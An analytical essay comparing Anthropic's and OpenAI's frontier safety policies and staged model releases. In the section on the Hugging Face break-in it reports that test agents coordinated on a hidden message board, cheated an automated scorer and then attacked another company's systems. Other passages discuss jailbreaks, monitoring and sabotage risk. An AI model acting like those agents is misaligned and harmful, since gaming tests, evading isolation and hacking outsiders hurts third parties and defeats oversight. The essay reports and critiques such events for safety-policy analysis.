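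Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the danger at level 3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. However, a thief can run a stolen copy without the safeguards and pass it on, so a single theft could do as much damage as a universal jailbreak.

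The change may still have been right. Protecting a company against its own most skilled staff is very expensive, and the effort might be better spent elsewhere. But the change weakened the standard by reducing the number of attackers the company had to stop, and Anthropic made it in the month when the standard first applied. It is unclear whether the company could have met the wider standard.

### Version 3 and the end of the pause commitment

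On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended more on subjective judgement than the company would like. For a model that crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised for models this capable.

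Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 and the threshold above it with a single threshold, based on the higher one. It was becoming unclear whether Anthropic's models had crossed the lower threshold, and after this change Anthropic no longer had to decide.

The same version removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic also stopped promising to protect future models against theft by governments, and instead recommended such protection for the whole industry. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explanation. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic might have concluded that these weapons were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

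In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had changed its mind partly because tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

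*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) illustrates the delay. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. When the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had already assessed a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The result is reassuring about the older models, though a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. To use this kind of evidence at a gate, a developer would have to hold back each new model for the length of a trial or assume that it is more dangerous than the model tested.

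Anthropic also described a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it removed the commitment before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

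Anthropic's remaining reason was that the strongest security might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that SL5, its highest security level, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is the most concrete of the three reasons, but it doesn't quite fit the new policy, in which Anthropic recommends security roughly equivalent to SL4, one level lower, for its most dangerous categories of model. RAND's finding about SL5 does not show that SL4 is unachievable.

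### Pressure to declare a model below the threshold

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, made a different argument, that the commitment was distorting the company's assessment of risk. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought staff would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards met the standard, because admitting otherwise would have meant a pause or severe restrictions.

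The argument is plausible because GAO found that a similar incentive led managers of weapons programmes to postpone difficult tests. A strict minimum can make the people who collect the evidence less honest if they are also penalised for a failure. Removing the penalty is one solution, but Anthropic could also have given the decision to people with no stake in the release, as the Pentagon does to some extent by keeping its operational testing office separate from the programmes. Karnofsky doubted that any commitment to pause the company could write would be right in all circumstances, and he wanted it to remain free to decide.

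### A broken promise?

Critics of version 3.0 accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Some said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people had chosen jobs because of it. Others made the more basic objection that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change a commitment whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient.

Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies and that early proposals had included exceptions for reckless competitors. He also said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. However, he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. The critics have the better case about that impression, since the promise was in the opening lines and the exception in a footnote.

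Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new version but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the commitment, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued two new documents. The regular Risk Report covers both public models and those that only Anthropic's staff use. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, without making them firm commitments.

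Their most useful observation is that the policy's starting point has changed. The old policy began with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if its competitors did not match them. The new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The outcome depends on other companies under both policies, but Anthropic previously had to justify weakening its safeguards, whereas now someone has to make the case for strengthening them.

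Williams and Freund also suggested undemanding commitments that Anthropic could have made without waiting for its competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

### The company's plans and its advice to the industry

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table summarises version 3.4.

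| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon for people with basic technical training | Keep or improve the level-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Extend protection at least as strong as level 3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near SL4 |
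| Enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Security research, detailed logs of AI development, checks on the models' behaviour, better tests of safeguards, and reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers leading states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

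Only the plans for chemical and biological weapons work much like a minimum, although the two columns look like a minimum and a target. For known weapons, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", separate AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Testers could check this promise by running the same attacks against the old and new filters. The plans for sabotage and automated research consist mostly of activities, and Anthropic could complete all of them and still find the model unsafe.

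The recommendations also fit poorly as targets, because they describe what Anthropic believes would keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", which is the purpose of a safety minimum. The company expects to meet them for known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee it. For new kinds of weapon and automated research, it may proceed without fully meeting them. A defence sponsor in this position would have to ask for a lower minimum, whereas Anthropic has in effect lowered its own and kept the old value as an aspiration.

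The policy's gate on deployment is also weak. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than for each release, although a significantly more capable public model needs its own analysis. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may use the model in the meantime. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. A report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, only if a major part of the argument for going ahead is that competitors' models create similar risks anyway.

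That last rule is sensible because it requires more senior approval when the company relies on its most convenient excuse. The board must also approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, which is Anthropic's closest equivalent to the validation authority in the old defence rules.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3 describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a model. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

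If Anthropic had such a model, or would soon have one, and had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would delay until it had that argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead. If Anthropic instead had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument, it would delay until its own protection was at least as good as theirs.

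The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay in the more likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. That one company is enough to prevent the second commitment from applying. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which suggests that the first commitment will rarely apply either. Anthropic would also have to know a great deal about its competitors' unreleased models and safeguards. Karnofsky himself described the appendix as a signal of intentions, with little upside or downside.

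Under a third commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it will not necessarily delay a release to do this. This commitment is more likely to have an effect because it requires evidence about only one competitor, but it covers only improvements that are cheap enough to copy.

### Redefining the threshold for automated research

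Anthropic published four more versions between April and July 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Defined the research threshold more precisely; confirmed that the company could still choose to pause | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Allowed the trust to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Strengthening |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon; changed the rules for reports on single models | Uncertain, because a revised threshold can catch more models or fewer |
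| 3.4 (8 July) | Narrowed the research threshold; guaranteed unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; required the company to disclose redactions | Mixed |

The research threshold is meant to warn that AI has begun to improve itself at a dramatically faster rate. A model could cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be crossed if the company observed or expected a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. In the policy's example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to tripling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain.

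Version 3.4 clarified that the overall pace of progress must double. If progress without AI would have slowed to half its earlier rate, and AI tools restored it to the earlier rate, AI would have doubled the speed of research compared with what it would have been. The threshold would still not be met, because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic argued that in such a case the trend might continue instead of accelerating. This reasoning fits the threshold's purpose, but the company's choice also made the threshold harder to cross.

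The exact definition soon mattered in the August Risk Report, which described the company's models as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, the research organisation that compared the twelve companies' frameworks, saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, which is 1.5% short of the threshold and about as close as the F-35A came to its required range. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

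On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its public share offering that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Zinner wrote on 12 November.

This is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument. When doing so would not trigger an automatic pause, Anthropic was willing to declare the threshold met based on forecasts, before it had conclusive measurements. But the declaration had much milder consequences for the company than it would have had under the old policy. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. It is unclear whether the declaration triggers the commitments on competitors, because they depend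 on a particular model crossing the threshold, or being about to.

### The safeguards that Anthropic built and kept

Anthropic has used the level-3 safeguards since May 2025. They include the filters, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security measures against theft. Anthropic first applied them as a precaution, without proof that any model had crossed the threshold. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic committed in version 3 to keep the safeguards, though it could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to remove them because they are expensive.

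Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without something like the policy. Teams across the company had to build the filters into its products, keep them fast and cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure partners selling the models also used the filters. Many of these teams had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. He was less sure that the result justified the effort. He helped run the policy, so he is not a neutral judge, but his account is specific and includes failures. For example, he thought staff had never fully agreed on what level-3 security required.

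Level 3 probably lasted because Anthropic had described it in detail and could achieve it at a reasonable cost. Level 4 had neither advantage. The Air Force's list of five F-35 faults probably worked for a similar reason.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also records that the company met one of the Roadmap's goals on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with those of the April to September reward programmes for its biological weapons filters. The goal was more testable than most of the policy because it included a clear comparison and a date, though Anthropic still judged its own success.

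Anthropic has also delayed work when it had not committed to do so. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. No incident had forced the delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

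*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing these steps, still called stopping or pausing AI development in general "infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing down. The delay weakens the claim that competition prevents one company from waiting, at least for six weeks. It does not replace the old commitment, because Anthropic chose when to stop and can choose when to start again.

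### METR's review of the August Risk Report

Version 3 requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Since version 3.2, Anthropic must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic began seeking reviews before they were required. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined whether the company's models might deliberately cause serious harm.

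The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. They had started before Anthropic began giving some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions at its request.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

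In a staged release, why the risk is low matters as much as how low it is. If a model is safe because it is not yet capable enough to do serious harm, the next increase in capability may remove that protection. Anthropic would then have to rely on its safeguards and monitoring, the parts of its case in which Jurkovic and colleagues had less confidence.

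## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its clause on competitors

OpenAI published its first frontier safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a dangerous model, but allows the company to lower them if a competitor is less careful. The main check comes at release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test, and the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had never planned to release.

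### High and Critical models

The framework covers three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk, while a "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat. In biology, for example, a High model could help someone with basic technical training produce a known threat, and a Critical one could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

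A High model needs security controls during development. If it is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use as well. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards, and the framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it does so.

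### Who decides what is sufficient

OpenAI bases the decision on two internal documents. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests and the scores, set in advance, that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the evidence that each safeguard works and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews both reports and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts.

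The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, who is also the person most responsible for the company's commercial success, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, or designates someone else to make it. Company leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without consulting it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

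Before release, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework sets no limit on the remaining risk. For each release, staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and the minimum level of effectiveness it has to reach. The framework gives no values for these levels. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, promised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify any level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because OpenAI can choose each level after it has seen what the model's safeguards achieve.

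### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version, which OpenAI (2023) labelled a beta, had a simpler rule. OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in every area of risk, then scored it again with its safeguards in place.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of risk | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
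| Condition for release | A score of medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or lower with safeguards | For a Critical model, adequate safeguards during development |
| Testing of safeguards | Repeat the capability tests on the protected model | Assess each safeguard separately |
| Clause on competitors | No | Yes |

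The 2023 rule was closer to a fixed minimum, since the same score applied to every model. But OpenAI later judged the method behind it flawed, with good reason. A model that refuses every test question would get a low score, even if a simple jailbreak could restore the dangerous ability. The new method tests the safeguards better but has no common standard for passing.

OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a risk under the framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a subject for research, without setting thresholds for them.

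The 2025 version still appears to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but said the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a revision was under way. The company's safety announcements from early October to 9 November do not include a revised version.

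### The clause on competitors

The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of risk, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the competitor has done.
- The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
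- Its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support this claim.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before, but they still cost money and block some legitimate work. The conditions also make the clause look like a controlled waiver. OpenAI has to announce when it uses the clause, whereas the public learned about many of the V-22's waivers from auditors. OpenAI also has to wait until the competitor has acted, but Anthropic's October 2024 exception applied even if a competitor was only about to cross a threshold.

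But the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with an attack, while a competitor's safeguards block 40%. The fourth condition would let OpenAI drop to 45%. Only the second condition could prevent this, and it is the vaguest of the four. Even with slightly better safeguards, OpenAI could do far more damage than a competitor with far fewer users. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could argue that its own reduction added little to the total risk. They could not keep undercutting one another, but they could all end up just above the weakest company. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from the physicist Max Tegmark.

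OpenAI may not need the clause to lower its standards. In every ordinary assessment, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, along with public evidence about their safeguards. It could therefore decide that weaker protection was sufficient because a competitor had already released a dangerous model. OpenAI would not have to call this an adjustment, so the four conditions would not apply. This is a bigger weakness than the clause itself, because the conditions can only control departures from a fixed minimum, and the framework doesn't set one.

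The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no such clause. It says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection, but it does not define "acceptable" numerically. OpenAI has also begun to argue for a different response to competition. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on leading developers to act together, with government support, to keep safety in step with capabilities. Anthropic's current commitments on competitors likewise lead only to delays or better safeguards.

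### Shorter testing before releases

On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published the new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, released on 16 April 2025. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

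OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned the shorter reviews. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the clause on competitors to growing pressure to release models quickly.

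The two periods are not directly comparable. Six months was the time available for GPT-4, while "less than a week" applied to some of o3's testers, and by then OpenAI had more experience with similar models. Automated tests can also do in hours what used to take people weeks, but they mostly find what their designers thought to look for, so they are likely to miss an ability that people discover after two months of experimenting.

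The framework favours automated tests because they suit more frequent releases. It provides for "periodic deeper dives" to check them, but sets no minimum testing time and does not require a slower study for each model. OpenAI can therefore shorten the tests to meet a release date without breaking a rule. The V-22's managers had to revise a written test plan to shorten testing, which left a record of the change.

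The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind these assessments in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in isolated environments and switched off some of the usual safeguards, because they would have hidden what the models could do. This is a normal way to collect evidence for a gate, but it means a model may be most dangerous during testing, before its developer has finished assessing the risk.

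OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat.

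Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

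Between 11 and 13 July, the agents reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained passwords, private code and a limited amount of internal data. By the time OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, agents had also gained control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI alerted Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI had received warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Its technical report describes a security alert on 27 June that led staff to a test in which agents were already using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before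 Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. The Marines had made a similar mistake when they repaired a V-22 after its hydraulic failure in February 2000 but missed the software fault.

Wijk and colleagues discussed this earlier activity only briefly. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the agents' records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's own investigation process. They spent six days at the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

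The framework warned that a model with High cyber abilities might get around the company's isolation and monitoring, and it required safeguards against misbehaviour for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI had rated one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. But the framework did not specify whether a test with thousands of agents counts as deployment, and in this test the agents ran with reduced safeguards.

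The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The June alert and the framework's warning are likely to matter in the case because OpenAI had both before the break-in.

### What OpenAI changed

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August and strengthened the isolation of its test environments so that a single breach would not give agents access to the internet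 or other internal networks.

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, which it had not done before. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

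The rule on pausing is probably the most important change. Staff on call now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule also adds a checkpoint during testing, which is when the harm occurred. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still developing a framework to make this a rule.

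### Astra, the first Critical model

On 7 August, while still dealing with the break-in, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the break-in. The framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

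On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level, but it did not.

OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the standard the framework required, but it wrote that standard after building the model, as a release approached, much as the Pentagon changed the F-35's flight profile after the aircraft had missed its range. The framework still had some effect, because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI also justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards rather than by invoking the clause on competitors.

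The published results show why a numerical minimum would have helped. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the framework sets no minimum to compare it with. If an attacker tried eight different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get past the model's refusals about half the time. OpenAI's other filters and monitoring would then have to stop the attack, and the announcement gave no failure rate for all the layers combined.

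OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, then extend access to other defenders. The company had first tried this form of staged release with GPT-2 in 2019.

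## Release to a few users first: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model continued any text a user gave it, often well enough to pass for human writing for a few paragraphs. OpenAI had already trained the full model but published only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam in bulk. It published the three larger versions over the next nine months.

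In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release publicly and gave it to selected organisations instead. OpenAI and Anthropic had each finished their most capable model before the first stage of release began, so each stage widened access to abilities that already existed.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's August 2019 report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* explained that the intervals between stages gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as model size (the number of parameters) increased.

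| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | OpenAI withheld the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions with research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI had found no malicious use and knew of five groups that had replicated the full model |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI had still found no strong evidence of misuse |

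Researchers at several universities studied GPT-2 between stages. At Cornell, they asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the last increase in size added much less credibility than the one before it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

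Some of these results were worrying, but none had a pass mark. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI planned in August to publish the full model within months, "barring adverse consequences" of the smaller releases. Under that condition, a wave of GPT-2 spam might have stopped the last stage, but OpenAI didn't define an adverse consequence or say how many would be too many. Spammers have no reason to reveal their tools, so finding no misuse was weak evidence that none had occurred.

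By then the delay was losing its purpose. In August, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated the full model. When OpenAI released its full model in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. It had kept to its schedule mainly to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

The last step was probably right, given the small gain in credibility and the copies that already existed. But OpenAI had published the model's weights at every stage, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. If the 774-million-parameter version had caused serious harm, OpenAI could have cancelled the next stage but could not have withdrawn that version. This didn't matter much because GPT-2 was weak.

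### Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private and let users reach the model only through hosted services, so it could withdraw access at any time. Its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work.

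The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks and did not require the restriction, so the company had to devise its own conditions for wider release. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class after making progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It would first try these safeguards on a less dangerous model from its Opus series.

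Anthropic appears to have tried the safeguards on weaker models first, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which was a sensible precaution. But the main condition for release had no numerical threshold, and Anthropic named nobody outside the company who had to agree. The purpose of the delay was to give defenders time, yet release did not depend on how they used it. Anthropic could have required, for example, that they fix a certain share of the known flaws before the public got a similar model.

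### How large was the jump?

The restriction made sense only if Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than the models anyone could already use. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by the independent research group Epoch AI, treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared the result with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributed this view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the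 maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

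Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, with significant gains in simulated multi-step attacks. The combined evidence supports a restriction, though more strongly for exploitation than for discovery. It also suggests that the restriction would be useful for only a limited time, since a seven-month lead over the trend should last about seven months.

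### From "yet to develop" to "robust enough"

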